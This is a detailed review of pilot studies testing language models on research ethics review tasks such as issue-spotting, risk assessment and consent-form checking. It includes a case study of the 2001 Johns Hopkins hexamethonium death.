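| EthicsLLM | – | – | 94% | 76% |

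Every general model did much better when it was given the rules. DeepSeek-V3 raised about as many flags with the rules as without them, but the share that were correct rose from a third to 85%. Training brought another large improvement. EthicsLLM was trained from Qwen3-8B, and when both were given the same rules and passages, Qwen3-8B found 55% of the violations and EthicsLLM found 94%.

For every 100 real violations, EthicsLLM would raise roughly 124 flags, about 29 of them mistaken. An office could probably handle that many mistaken flags, because a person can dismiss one by reading the passages it is based on. GPT-4.1 on its own would raise about 70 flags, 54 of them mistaken, and would miss 85 of the violations.

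The way the test was run may have lowered the unaided models' scores. The answer key contained rule violations, and a model without the rule list was not told which concerns would count. A model that flagged a study's design as unwise might have been right and still have been marked as raising a false alarm. The team also switched off step-by-step reasoning for every model. That probably held back the general models, since reasoning tended to improve their answers to regulatory questions in a separate quiz. DeepSeek-R1, a model built for reasoning, had the best scores on that quiz, with 83% on general research ethics and 82% on regulations, compared with EthicsLLM's best scores of 76% and 66%. The team did not run DeepSeek-R1 on the test with real applications.

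The 94% is a little surprising given the results of the same quiz. EthicsLLM beat GPT-4.1 by only three or four points on the quiz, with reasoning off for both, but by 31 points on the real applications, where both models were given the same rules. Perhaps knowing the answers to ethics questions has little to do with checking an application. Another team should repeat the test, and Ding and colleagues say they are releasing the data, the model and the evaluation tools.

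The experts' marks were the answer key and no committee member took the test, so nobody knows how many of the violations an ordinary reviewer would have found. Hall and colleagues' findings on exempt protocols are a reason not to assume that reviewers would have found nearly all of them. The applications were mostly standard life-science studies, and Ding and colleagues acknowledge that high-risk trials, studies across several centres and sensitive social research are poorly represented.

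Experts also scored how professional each report was, meaning its clarity, completeness and tone. GPT-4.1 on its own scored 0.41 out of 1 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.20, although DeepSeek-V3 had found slightly more violations with fewer false alarms. When DeepSeek-V3 received the rules, its sensitivity more than doubled, but its professionalism score stayed at 0.20. An office that chose a tool by reading a few sample reports could easily pick the less accurate one.

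Ready-made chatbots fall far short of Mirror. Hosseini and colleagues cite a preliminary review of 42 ChatGPT-based applications offered as help with IRB submissions. Only four had any IRB-specific training, and one of those was trained on a single consent form. Only five could describe what an IRB does, which research it reviews and what informed consent normally requires. Some custom chatbots are presented as tools to help boards review applications, but Hosseini and colleagues found no published report on whether they work.

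### Finding what the document states

General models have done best at extracting information, though they had a lot of help in getting their best results. Fukataki and colleagues used a fictional protocol that Japan's health ministry had published for training reviewers. It describes a phase II trial (a fairly early test of whether a treatment works) of the cancer drug trastuzumab in patients with no standard treatment left. The researchers set up four versions of ChatGPT with fixed Japanese instructions. One extracted the study's aims and background, and another extracted its design. The third extracted the risks and benefits from the protocol, and the fourth extracted them from the consent form. Each version ran ten times on GPT-4 and ten times on GPT-4o, and one assessor compared the outputs with the documents.

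GPT-4 and GPT-4o both reported the design, risks and benefits accurately in every run. GPT-4 was fully accurate on the aims and background in 30% of runs and GPT-4o in 80%, and both were partly accurate in the rest. GPT-4o came out just over a year after GPT-4, so these failure rates go out of date quickly. Stronger models have since replaced both, and every other general-purpose model in these pilots.

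The perfect score on risks and benefits is less impressive because the instructions gave the numbers of the sections in which the protocol and the consent form list them, so the model only had to summarise an existing list. Some outputs still shortened "trastuzumab BS" to "trastuzumab", losing the letters that mark a biosimilar, a close copy of the original drug. The models also handled PDF files poorly when they had a complex layout or stored text as images. Converting the files to Word and standardising the headings gave steadier results, but a real office receives files in whatever form its researchers send them.

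Fukataki and colleagues then gave GPT-4o a looser request. They told it that it was an IRB reviewer and asked it to extract the benefits for participants, without pointing it to a section. Over ten runs it listed between three and eight benefits, 5.3 on average. The structured instructions had produced the same two each time, closer follow-up and more treatment options. The lists from the looser request included the protection of personal information and compensation for health risks, which are safeguards, and the collection of clinical data, which mainly benefits science. They also included a better quality of life, which the trial had yet to demonstrate. A board that weighed the trial's risks against such a list would count the same safeguards twice, and the number it counted would vary between runs.

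The researchers also measured consistency generously. They rated reproducibility as "high" if at least eight of ten runs were at least partly consistent with the document, so they rated GPT-4 "high" on aims and background even though only three runs were fully accurate. They did not compare the outputs with human reviews, and they left testing ethical judgement to a later phase.

The results for a single fictional trial may not carry over to others, but *Large Language Models for Clinical Trial Protocol Assessments* (2025) tested ChatGPT on 15 clinical trial protocols. The tasks were to extract features of the design, identify the regulatory guidelines relevant to the statistical and dosing analyses, and evaluate the planned statistical tests. The researchers did not ask for a review of the whole protocol because they expected the model's performance on such a broad task to be hard to evaluate.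 *Evaluating Large Language Models for Quality Control in Research Ethics Review* tested three models on a similarly narrow task, checking participant information sheets against official standards, and found Claude 3.5 Sonnet the most accurate.

Even if models get better at extraction, an accurate summary will still repeat any false claims in the original. A model that correctly reported the false claim of FDA clearance in the Government Accountability Office's undercover test would have received a perfect score for extraction without helping the board.

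### Noticing what the document leaves out

Grohmann built EthicAlly to flag the problems a committee would be likely to raise. This assumes that different reviewers would raise roughly the same problems. But in *Comparing Human and LLM Ethical Analyses* (Hey, Walsh and Mustafaraj, 2025), two ethicists and two language models analyzed the same proposal, and the ethicists did not agree on much.

The proposal, from a research group led by one of the three, was about "Sephora kids", children who promote beauty products on YouTube and TikTok. The group planned to collect videos by or for young girls, transcribe them, and study how the language about beauty had changed since 2020. One of the ethicists had worked on clinical trials for more than ten years, and the other was a philosophy professor with more than five years on ethics committees. The free versions of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each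 produced five reports from nearly the same instructions. Two of the researchers then sorted everything in the twelve reports into distinct issues and counted how often each came up. The table shows most of the issues.

| Issue | Ethicists (of 2) | GPT-4o reports (of 5) | Claude reports (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in the data collected | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Privacy | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Vulnerability of the children | 2 | 5 | 5 |
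| Reasons for not seeking consent | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Harm to the community | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Bias in the choice of subjects | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Data security | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Fit between question and methods | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Harm to the research team | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Environmental cost of the AI tools | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Whether this is research on human subjects | 1 | 0 | 0 |

One ethicist raised five issues and the other raised ten, with only three in common. Every model report raised those three. This is encouraging, but all the reviewers had received a list of common categories that included privacy, vulnerable populations and scientific validity, so the models had a strong hint about the issues they handled best. The list doesn't fully explain which issues the models raised, since it also included fair selection of subjects and no Claude report raised bias in that selection.

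The ethicists raised twelve distinct issues between them. By the paper's count, a single model report contained about six of these on average, while the ten reports together contained ten of the twelve. Running a model several times, or running two models, would therefore catch more issues than a single report, but someone would have more to read when combining the results. Mori, Watanabe and Kosugi (2025) make a related argument in *Exploring ethical considerations in medical research*, where they asked ChatGPT-3.5 about the ethics of an imaginary study. They argue that committees need opinions from many angles but lack the resources to recruit enough members.

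Seven of the ten model reports mentioned data security, but neither ethicist did. The models may have caught something the ethicists overlooked, or the ethicists may have considered the matter settled because the proposal already promised to store the data securely and remove identities before the analysis. Counting issues doesn't show whether each one was worth raising, and Hey and colleagues themselves insist that a high-quality review of a sound study might raise no issues at all.

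None of the model reports came close to that. Each listed between six and nine issues, most often eight, and the average was 7.6 for both models. Hey and colleagues suspect that this reflects the usual length of a model's answer more than the ethics of the proposal. The instructions may have contributed, because they asked for 500 to 1,000 words, with an explanation, an evaluation and recommendations for each issue, which leaves room for about eight. Human reviewers vary much more. According to figures cited in *Large Language Models for Clinical Trial Protocol Assessments*, reviewers of 52 trial protocols submitted to the Gates Foundation made from 13 to 52 recommendations per protocol, with a median of 28. Those figures count recommendations rather than issues, and they come from different protocols, but the number of problems presumably depends on the study. If a model lists eight issues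 for nearly everything, a committee can't judge from the length of the list how worried to be.

The most instructive omission from the model reports was the question of whether the project was research on human subjects at all. One ethicist raised it because the group would collect public videos without approaching anybody, but no model report did. In the United States this question comes first, because a project that is not research on human subjects falls outside the board's authority. The instructions asked for a list of ethical issues, which implied that a review was needed, but the ethicists had almost the same instructions. The model reports listed a page of concerns about the project. The university's board, which reviewed it separately, found it exempt, the lightest form of review, after staff had made sure that precautions were in place.

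Hey and colleagues conclude that researchers could benefit from such reports now, particularly while they are still designing a study. The evidence is good enough for that use, since a student who had never thought about consent for scraped videos would learn something from any of the ten reports, and an unnecessary warning would waste a few minutes. The evidence is much weaker for committee review, because it covers a single proposal and a committee would want to know which of the eight concerns should delay the study.

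#### A simulated committee

Mirror also has a mode for riskier studies, in which copies of the model play the members of a committee. Five copies play experts in ethics, the life sciences, medicine, law and the study's own field, and a sixth plays a member of the public. Each lists concerns under ten headings, such as consent, justice and conflicts of interest, then puts them to another copy that plays the principal investigator, the researcher in charge of the study. A concern counts as provisionally resolved when the copy that raised it accepts the answer. A final copy, playing the committee's secretary, writes up the result.

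Ding and colleagues tested this on ten invented proposals in which senior ethics experts had planted problems that no explicit rule covers. One proposal was for a survey of families with a hereditary disease, with optional genetic testing. GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model both flagged consent, privacy and the security of genetic data. Mirror flagged a more specific problem, that a test might reveal that a child is not biologically related to one of the stated parents. The proposal didn't mention this, and it lacked the plan an experienced geneticist would expect for telling the family and supporting them afterwards.

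This is the best published example of a model finding an ethical problem not mentioned in the text. But it is one of only two cases that Ding and colleagues describe in detail, and the experts who compared the systems gave free-form opinions instead of scores. The paper describes the general models as single reviewers in one place and as part of the same committee arrangement as Mirror in another. If they worked alone, either the simulated debate or the special training could explain the difference. Evidence from a neighbouring field suggests that the training matters more. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (2026), a simulated panel was no better than the baseline at finding flaws planted in six British grant proposals, whereas reviewing one section at a time worked significantly better.

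The simulated investigator has no information about the real researcher's intentions beyond what is in the application. In both published cases, it gave no adequate answer and the concern stayed open. But a language model can easily invent a plausible safeguard that the researcher never planned. The expert copy might then mark the concern as resolved, when a real committee would have raised it with the researcher.

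### Assessing risk

To assess risk, a reviewer must list the possible harms to participants, estimate how likely and how severe each one is, look for ways to reduce them, and weigh what remains against the benefits. Listing the harms is issue-spotting. Estimating them takes evidence from medicine or the social sciences, which may not be in the protocol, and weighing them against the benefits takes judgement. The early pilots suggest that models did well on most of a review but failed at assessing risk.

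Hosseini and colleagues discuss a study in which Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan gave ChatGPT, Poe Assistant and Google Bard ten scenarios from an IRB's work. The chatbots recognised vulnerable populations, pointed out conflicts of interest and suggested corrective action. But their risk assessments were incomplete or inconsistent, and their suggestions for monitoring research sites were poor. None of them dealt consistently with the quorum, the minimum attendance a board needs to make a valid decision. Hosseini and colleagues add that the study did not evaluate the quality of the chatbots' assessments, so we know only that the chatbots raised the right topics where they succeeded. ADA News' *Streamlining research proposal review process with AI*, a short summary for American dentists, reports that Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan wanted people to check whether the output was accurate and appropriate.

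The failures over quorum and over risk probably have different remedies. A system can retrieve the regulation and quote its requirements for a quorum, but it can't retrieve a risk assessment for a new study, because no document contains one.

The same two researchers also tested four language models on seven validated case studies. They asked the models about the eligibility criteria, participants' vulnerability, the information participants should receive, the balance of risk and benefit, and whether a placebo was justified. The four models gave broadly similar answers. In some cases, a single prompt produced weak answers on whether the placebo was suitable, how to reduce the risks, and which risks participants might face. Using several prompts improved the answers on all three.

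That improvement mainly helps a reviewer who knows what to ask next. Someone who already doubts that a placebo is acceptable in a trial for severe depression can press the model on it. A less experienced member who reads a fluent first answer that omits a risk has no particular reason to ask again. An office could write follow-up questions in advance and put them to the model for every protocol, much as Mirror checks every applicable rule, but somebody would still have to anticipate the risk. The four models also gave similar answers, and a second model is a poor check on the first if both tend to leave out the same thing.

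A model did better in Mirror's second published case, a proposal for a clinical trial of a traditional herbal formula whose ingredients count in China as both food and medicine. GPT-4.1 and the DeepSeek model found no major ethical concerns and cited the complete paperwork, standard recruitment criteria and suitable safety monitoring. Mirror flagged possible interactions between the ingredients and a possible failure to assess each ingredient's toxicity for the patients in the trial. The general models appear to have treated the product's familiarity and the complete paperwork as signs of safety. The board that approved the fake surgical device made a similar mistake.

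Asking for missing safety data is a sound response to an unknown risk, but it doesn't estimate how large the risk is. The pilots tested whether a model names a risk and proposes a precaution. They haven't compared a model's estimate of how likely a harm is with what later happened to participants. Committees have no record of such comparisons either, so a study would need to start with completed trials whose side effects are known and that weren't described in the model's training data.

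### Deciding what the problems amount to

None of these pilots compares a model's verdicts with real committees' decisions on the same studies. Hey and colleagues asked for issues and recommendations, but not whether the study should go ahead. In Ding and colleagues' main test, experts marked broken rules, but an application can break a minor rule and still be safe. For full-board review, Ding and colleagues used case studies because, they say, open-ended deliberation "does not admit objective quantitative metrics".

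Committ

ees' decisions can help test a model even though committees sometimes disagree. When they split over waiving consent for the PARITY study, neither answer was simply the correct one. But if a model approved a study that every committee had rejected, or demanded sweeping changes to one that all of them had approved unchanged, the disagreement would need explaining. The standardised protocol that 14 American hospitals approved without revision would be a good test of whether a model demands such changes. Judging by the reports in Hey and colleagues' pilot, a general model would probably have made about eight comments on it.

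Journal peer review offers a hint of what such a comparison might find. In *Current capabilities of large language models as peer reviewers for manuscripts* (2026), human reviewers initially rejected 73% of 300 manuscripts submitted to ophthalmology journals, while ChatGPT and Gemini each rejected 2%. ChatGPT mostly asked for major revisions (68%) and Gemini for minor ones (66%). The models accepted almost nothing as it stood, so they evidently found faults in nearly every manuscript, but they hardly ever treated those faults as a reason to reject it.

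The parallel with ethics review is loose. Journals turn down competent papers because they are short of space or want something more novel, whereas an ethics committee has no quota of studies to fill. Telling the models in the prompt how selective the journals were might also have changed their answers a good deal. General models can also reject a proposal. EthicAlly, which runs on one, judged the orthopaedic surgeon's proposal unacceptable as it stood, though the conflict in that fictional case was plain and the remedy was easy.

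A harder case would be a study that no revision could fix, such as a placebo trial that leaves seriously ill patients without an effective treatment. A model with the habits of those peer reviewers might suggest a clearer consent form, closer monitoring and a better data plan. Even if each suggestion were sensible, the committee would still have to notice that the study should not take place.

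## Can a model tell whether a consent form is adequate?

A committee that checks a consent form must judge whether the form contains the elements the rules require, whether its intended readers can follow the language, and whether it describes the same study as the protocol. The committee must also judge whether the people who receive the form would understand the study and choose freely whether to join.

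A model can check a consent form's elements, readability and agreement with the protocol by comparing the form with other written material. But understanding and free choice depend on the people involved and the setting. The FDA's *Informed Consent* (2023) gives the example of a study that collects extra tissue during planned surgery. Researchers who wait to ask for consent until the patient is in the preoperative area generally fail to minimise undue influence, which sways people by improper means short of a threat. Explaining the study at an earlier visit could solve the problem without any change to the form. The Common Rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2019) also covers the setting. It requires researchers to give people enough opportunity to consider whether to take part, and to minimise the possibility of coercion or undue influence.

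Suppose the sleeping-drug trial takes place at a clinic whose director is both the lead researcher and the patients' doctor. The director uses routine appointments to invite patients to join. The consent form has every required section, in short sentences, and states that taking part is voluntary. Under "benefits" it reads, "The new pill will help you sleep." According to the protocol, one small earlier trial found an improvement and another found none. The form presents an uncertain benefit as a fact, and patients may find it hard to refuse the person who treats them.

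### Required elements

The Common Rule requires consent forms to cover nine basic elements, including the study's purpose and procedures, its foreseeable risks, any alternative treatments and the right to withdraw. It requires nine more where appropriate, such as extra costs to the participant. Some forms lack even the basic elements. *Informed Consent Disclosures and Minimum Requirements in AI Clinical Trials* (2026) examined the forms of 114 trials involving AI on ClinicalTrials.gov, a US trial registry. Twenty-one forms mentioned no risks and 15 gave no emergency contact, though the public versions may differ from the ones participants signed.

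While developing a system that drafts consent forms, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *InformGen*, tested whether a model could check them. They turned FDA guidance into 18 rules for four sections of a form, and GPT-4o judged whether each draft met them. People applied the same rules to the drafts for 100 of the trials. On procedures and risks, GPT-4o passed more than 80% of what people passed and failed more than 85% of what they failed. On the study's purpose and duration, it agreed with people noticeably less often about failures than about passes. Wang and colleagues describe GPT-4o as the stricter judge there, but if "negative" in the paper means a broken rule, as one would expect, these figures mean it was too lenient. The drafts also came from GPT-4o or its smaller version, so the test doesn't show how well the model would judge forms written by researchers.

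A more general reason to doubt models on this task is that a missing element leaves no text to point to. In *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (2025), models checked clinical trial reports against CONSORT, a standard list of what such reports should contain. They were good at confirming that an item was present but mostly could not identify omissions reliably. The best models reached a kappa of about 0.28, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The models had no special training or worked examples, which may have held them back.

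*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) isolated the problem using pairs of medical consultation notes that differed by one error. It measured how often a model scored the flawed note below the sound one, with 0.5 equal to a coin flip. Across eight ways of setting up the model, the results were 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when a fact was missing. Rewording the instructions or taking a vote among several answers didn't make the models usable. Models did better when they first listed the facts in the consultation and then looked for each one in the note, but the more sensitive version of this method still found only 37% of the notes with omissions, with false alarms on 6% of sound notes. In an earlier experiment by another team, doctors caught omissions about as often as other errors, so the weakness may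 be particular to models.

The regulations list what a consent form must include, so a model can check a form against that list. But the list requires a description of "reasonably foreseeable risks" without specifying what they are for a given study. A model could confirm that the sleeping-drug form has a section on risks without noticing that the section omits dependence.

Models can also judge what they find too leniently. In *Agentic AI Framework for Hypothesis-to-Report Clinical Research* (2026), a model gave three research reports an average of 96% on a reporting checklist, while people gave them 82%. The model accepted a statement that the computer code was "available upon request", whereas the human evaluation required a public copy. Similarly, a model might accept "The new pill will help you sleep" as the statement about benefits that a consent form needs.

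### What a form permits

One of the basic elements of consent is a statement of whether researchers might reuse participants' data or samples in later studies. The largest test of a model on real consent forms, published in October 2026, covers only this subject. Amugongo and colleagues, who work at the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim and the Munich firm Staburo, wanted to know what each form allowed Boehringer to do with data from its trials. Boehringer therefore has an interest both in the tool working and in finding that the forms permit reuse.

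The system uses retrieval-augmented generation, searching each form by keyword and by meaning, and has GPT-4.1 answer 21 questions written by experts. One is whether independent outside researchers may use the data. For most questions the model can answer yes, no or, if the form doesn't address the point, "not applicable". It must also quote the passage it relied on and explain its reasoning. Processing took about two minutes per form, compared with seven for a manual review, but someone still has to check the answers.

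On the first 438 forms, 81.6% of the model's answers matched the experts'. The team then tested it on 488 new forms, revising the instructions three times as they went. Accuracy was 84.0% on the first 89 of these forms and 92.1% on the last 104. The experts were co-authors of the study. For the second set, they decided the correct answers while comparing them with the model's, which may have biased some of their judgements towards the model's answers.

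These percentages are for single answers. The system got all 21 answers right for only 186 of the 488 forms (38%). If the errors had fallen at random, about 10% of the forms would have had none, so the errors must have been concentrated in certain forms. The pattern depended partly on country. The system got every answer right for 32 of 39 Polish forms and all ten Norwegian ones, but for only six of 51 South Korean forms and one of 15 Japanese forms, so the overall average would be of little use to a hospital in Seoul.

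The system did worst on restrictions. Experts found wording that limited reuse in some further way in 108 forms, and the system identified ten of them. Its accuracy on that question was 71%, lower than the 78% it would have scored by answering "no" every time. Restrictions have no standard phrasing, and Amugongo and colleagues point out that human reviewers find them difficult too. But a participant who agreed to a study because of such a limit would expect the company to notice it.

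Almost half of all the errors came from forms that didn't address the question. For instance, 192 forms left open whether the company could use the data to learn about any medicine at all, and the system recognised this in only 88 of them. When it was wrong, it usually quoted a real passage but read too much into it, so a reviewer who only checks that the quotation is in the form will miss the mistake.

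This task is much narrower than ethics review. The system identifies what a form permits. A committee also has to consider whether the researchers should request so much, and whether participants will notice that they have agreed to it.

### Readability

Readability is the easiest of the four to automate, and it doesn't need a language model. The Flesch-Kincaid formula, which is built into Microsoft Word, calculates an American school grade from the average length of sentences and words. Many boards ask for an eighth-grade level, but *Large Language Models in Informed Consent* (Bierer, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that forms are still long and written above most participants' reading level. In the study of AI trials, only 16 of the 114 forms were short and simple enough to meet the researchers' limits.

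Models can write simpler forms, at least when given examples. In *Transforming Informed Consent Generation Using Large Language Models*, Shi, Luzuriaga and colleagues (2025) had Mistral 8x22B, an open model, write the "key information" section for four studies at a Massachusetts medical school. The Common Rule requires consent forms to begin with this short summary. The model did poorly when the team simply asked for an eighth-grade level, and better when given examples of text above and below that level. Its sections averaged grade 8.0 and the researchers' own averaged 8.4, a difference that could easily be chance.

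Eight evaluators, all co-authors, compared the two versions without knowing which was which and rated them about equally complete and accurate. On risks and discomforts, for example, the model averaged 2.63 out of 3 and the human authors 2.38. With four studies and two evaluators for each, the comparison could have missed a real difference in either direction.

The more striking result was for "understandability", where the model's forms scored 91% and the human-written forms 67%. These scores come from eight yes-or-no items, such as whether the text states the study's purpose, describes the risks and tells people that taking part is voluntary. The items check whether a form contains certain elements, but no prospective participant read the forms. The same scoring system gives a point for readability if a form avoids comparing numerical risks, though someone deciding whether to join may want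 that comparison.

A consent form can get a good reading grade and still mislead. The Flesch-Kincaid formula puts "The new pill will help you sleep" below first-grade level and "We do not know if the new pill will help you sleep" at about first-grade level. If the pill's effect is unknown, the first sentence is misleading, but it gets the slightly better score.

### Agreement with the protocol

To check a form against the protocol, a reviewer has to find the same facts in two documents, one of which may run to a hundred pages. Fukataki and colleagues showed with a fictional trial that a model can find them. Comparing them is harder. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o check drafts against up to five key facts per section, taken from the consent forms that people had written for the same trials. Depending on the section, it recognised 84% to 96% of the facts that human checkers considered correct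 and 79% to 95% of those they considered wrong or missing, so in the weakest section about a fifth of the failures went undetected.

Wang and colleagues' drafting system also produces two tables that may be more useful to committees than the model's verdicts. Before drafting anything, it extracts a schedule of visits and procedures and a list of each procedure's risks from the protocol, with links to the source pages. In a test on 20 trials, people corrected these tables before the system wrote its drafts, and the drafts' factual accuracy rose to as much as 90%. A reviewer could use the tables to check a consent form by looking for each listed risk in it. This method improved Fox and colleagues' results, and it would expose the missing warning about dependence. Wang and colleagues built the tables for drafting and didn't test them for this use.

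Checking a consent form against the protocol can be no more reliable than the protocol itself. One of the four studies in Shi and colleagues' comparison involved COVID-19 tests, and the model's summary omitted their common discomforts because the protocol did. The human author had included them. A check against the protocol would have passed the model's version and might have flagged the human author's better one. This matters more as drafting tools spread. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) offers its researchers ConsentCrafter, which drafts a form from the protocol, and NIH tells them to check that the information on risks is complete and accurate. If one model drafts the form from the protocol and another checks it against the protocol, neither is likely to identify a risk that the protocol omits.

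Comparing the form with other documents can help. Of the 114 AI trials, 66 had forms that didn't disclose the type of AI or its use, but only 34 had registry entries with the same gap. So for at least 32 trials, the researchers had told the registry something they hadn't told participants.

### Understanding and free choice

The FDA warns against both faults found in the sleeping-drug form. Overstating a possible benefit may lead people to join a study they would otherwise have refused. A researcher who is also the patient's doctor should make sure the patient knows that refusing won't affect their care.

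| Check | "The new pill will help you sleep" | The patient's own doctor recruits |
|---|---|---|
| Required elements | Passes, because the form describes a benefit | Passes, because the form calls participation voluntary |
| Readability | Passes | Passes |
| Agreement with the protocol | Fails, because the earlier trials had mixed results | Passes, because the protocol describes the same arrangement |
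| Understanding and free choice | Fails, if patients come away expecting better sleep | Fails, if patients don't feel able to refuse |

The comparison with the protocol catches the promise about sleep only because this protocol describes the earlier trials candidly. No comparison of documents would catch recruitment by the patient's own doctor. A model that reviews the whole application may still object to it, as EthicAlly did when a surgeon proposed to interview patients on the surgeon's own ward, but only if the application discloses who will ask patients to take part. *Minimizing the Possibility of Coercion or Undue Influence in the Consent Process*, from the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences, tells researchers that their applications contain few specifics about how they will prevent undue influence. A model could help by returning such answers with a request for details.

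Even if a nurse invites the patients instead, some may still worry about disappointing their doctor. *RESPECT*, a paper on a chatbot that talks people through consent, lists deference to authority and the wish to appear a "model" participant among the pressures that can compromise consent. A patient can understand the statement that refusing won't affect their care and still not believe it.

Researchers can test understanding before a study begins by giving the form to people like the intended participants and asking them to explain it in their own words. If several readers of the sleeping-drug form expect the pill to work, the form needs rewriting, whatever its reading grade. A model could draft the questions for such a test, but the evidence has to come from the readers. Neither Shi and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues tried their drafts on prospective participants. Free choice is harder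 to test in advance, because pressure to take part arises when a particular doctor asks a particular patient, and the documents the committee receives may not show it.

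## Which harms would a machine reviewer miss?

Some harms are hard to detect from a study's file. For example, it is hard to tell from a consent form whether a patient is reluctant to refuse their own doctor. Other harms depend on facts nobody wrote down, look harmless to a reader who doesn't know the place, or come from a method nobody has tried before. The table sorts these harms by cause because the remedies differ.

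| Why a model would miss the harm | Example | What would help | Do human committees miss it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fact isn't in the file | A lung study that gave volunteers a chemical sold for laboratory use | More information, including visits to the site | Yes |
| The harm depends on local life | Interviews about contraception in a small town | Talking to people who live there | Yes, unless a member knows the place |
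| The harm falls on a group | Sedation studies that enrolled patients without consent | Data on who will take part, and contact with their community | Yes |
| The method has no precedent | An early gene therapy trial | Small first steps and close monitoring | Yes |
| Earlier reviewers overlooked it | A model trained on a board's past approvals | An outside standard | Yes, because the decisions were theirs |

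The death of a healthy volunteer at Johns Hopkins University in 2001 involved several of these causes. It also involved a poor literature search, which a machine might have improved.

### The death of Ellen Roche

Ellen Roche was a 24-year-old technician at the university's asthma centre. In spring 2001 she joined a study of how a deep breath protects healthy airways. The researchers had volunteers inhale hexamethonium to block the nerves they thought were responsible. Doctors had used the drug against high blood pressure in the 1950s and 1960s. Roche was the third volunteer to inhale it. She developed a cough the next day, her lungs failed, and she died about a month later, on 2 June. Hosseini and colleagues cite the case as a warning about AI in ethics review, but misdate her death to 1998.

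The lead researcher, Alkis Togias, had searched PubMed (the US government's index of medical papers) and consulted current textbooks. The protocol cited four papers in which 20 people had inhaled hexamethonium without any reported harm. It didn't cite the papers from the 1950s and early 1960s that described lung damage in patients who took the drug as a treatment. In its official investigation, OHRP (2001) concluded that this evidence was "readily available" through routine database searches and in recent textbooks on lung pathology.

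That judgement may be a little harsh on the databases. *1966 and all that* (McLellan, 2001) explained that PubMed then went back only to the mid-1960s. A separate database held citations from roughly 1958 to 1965, but many researchers may not have known about it. Its records had no abstracts and only a few subject headings, which didn't match current terms. According to *The Blame Game* (Quint, 2001), searchers needed the heading "Methonium Compounds" to find the earliest papers. Still, a trained searcher could have found the warnings, since medical librarians who repeated the search after Roche's death quickly found relevant papers, and Testing Treatments' *Could checking the evidence first have prevented a death?* notes that later publications had cited the old warnings.

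No search could have found everything. California Healthline's *UCSF 1978 Study Didn’t Report Outcomes* says that two volunteers fell ill in the study that Togias used as the main evidence that large inhaled doses were safe. One went to an emergency room with chest tightness and shortness of breath. The researchers left both illnesses out of their report because they didn't think hexamethonium had caused them. Even without that omission, a study of 20 people is weak evidence that a drug is safe. If a drug injured one person in seven, there would still be about a 5% chance that nobody in a group of 20 would be injured.

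#### What the board did not ask

OHRP found that the board had neither received nor requested any data on what inhaled hexamethonium does to animals, and had too little information on its safety in people. The board also knew too little about where the drug came from, how pure it was and how the researchers would prepare it. The researchers had bought it from a chemical supplier, and its label restricted it to laboratory use and ruled out use as a drug. The board learned of the label only after Roche had gone into hospital. It had approved a consent form that called hexamethonium a "medication" and didn't mention possible lung damage.

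Individual members had asked better questions than the board did. The FDA (2001) inspected the board's records and found that two members had asked in writing about the drug's status with the agency, which must normally clear an unapproved drug before researchers test it on people. Another member had asked when the manufacturer made the drug and how anyone would check its potency if it was old. A fourth question concerned the dose. The inspectors found no record that anyone had sent these questions to Togias. Six members had noted that they never received the consent form.

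Asking the FDA might have changed the study. *Hospital halts research after volunteer’s death* reports that Hopkins's own review committee concluded the board should have asked Togias to get the agency's opinion. David Lepay, an adviser at the FDA, told Bren (2001) that the agency would have reviewed the toxicity data and required the consent form to state that the drug was unapproved and that using it this way might carry unknown risks.

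#### Whether a model would have found the warnings

A model that read only the protocol would have had the same four reassuring papers as the board. With a wide search tool, it would have had a better chance. It could try a drug's older names, search by meaning instead of by heading, and follow references from recent articles back to old ones. It could also check specialist sites such as Pneumotox, which covers lung disease caused by drugs. Pneumotox's *Hexamethonium* page now lists papers from 1959 and 1962.

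But the model could also have repeated the omission. Hosseini and colleagues warn that AI searches may rely on publicly available abstracts, and the old records had none. A model that found nothing might report that the drug had no known lung toxicity, which a busy reviewer could take as evidence of safety. Even if the model had found the right papers, someone would still have had to decide whether lung damage in patients on long-term treatment mattered for a healthy person inhaling the drug in an experiment.

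Hosseini and colleagues argue that AI review could make deaths like Roche's more likely. Using AI for the literature search seems more likely to reduce that risk, provided that the model lists the databases and years it covered and a librarian checks the list. Giving the protocol from Roche's study to a current model wouldn't be a good test, because its training data almost certainly includes accounts of her death. A fairer test would use an obscure drug whose dangers appear only in old, badly indexed papers.

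A good search would not have fixed the board's procedures, though. The board already had sensible questions in writing and apparently did nothing with them, so it could have ignored a model's question about lung damage too.

### Facts that never reach the file

Some of the most important facts about the hexamethonium study didn't exist when the board approved it in September 2000. OHRP found that the researchers later changed the liquid they dissolved the drug in, skipped a test the protocol required for each batch of solution, and changed the equipment that delivered the spray. They didn't ask the board about any of these changes. When the FDA (2001) inspected Togias's work, it found no record of how much sodium bicarbonate the researchers had added to the solution for the second and third volunteers.

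The clearest warning came from the first volunteer, who inhaled hexamethonium on 23 April and had a cough from 25 April to 3 May. She also had shortness of breath and reduced lung function. Togias put the symptoms down to a virus and didn't report them to the board, and the researchers gave the drug to more people before she had recovered. Neither a model nor the board could have found any of this in the original application, although the board could have required a pause after each volunteer and an immediate report of any breathing trouble.

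A better model would help with gaps that are visible in the file. It could flag a protocol that doesn't specify who will supply or prepare a drug, but the missing information would have to come from a purity certificate, a pharmacist or a visit to the clinic. Software could also check a medical licence against the official register, which none of the three boards did in the Government Accountability Office's undercover test.

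It is harder to tell from records whether an investigator supervises staff properly. Colleagues may know, which is an argument for local review, but familiarity can also make a committee less careful. Hopkins officials told OHRP that the board had relied on Togias's submission because it knew Togias as an experienced researcher. A model wouldn't have relied on personal acquaintance, but it might have given similar weight to a long list of publications.

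### What exposure costs in a particular place

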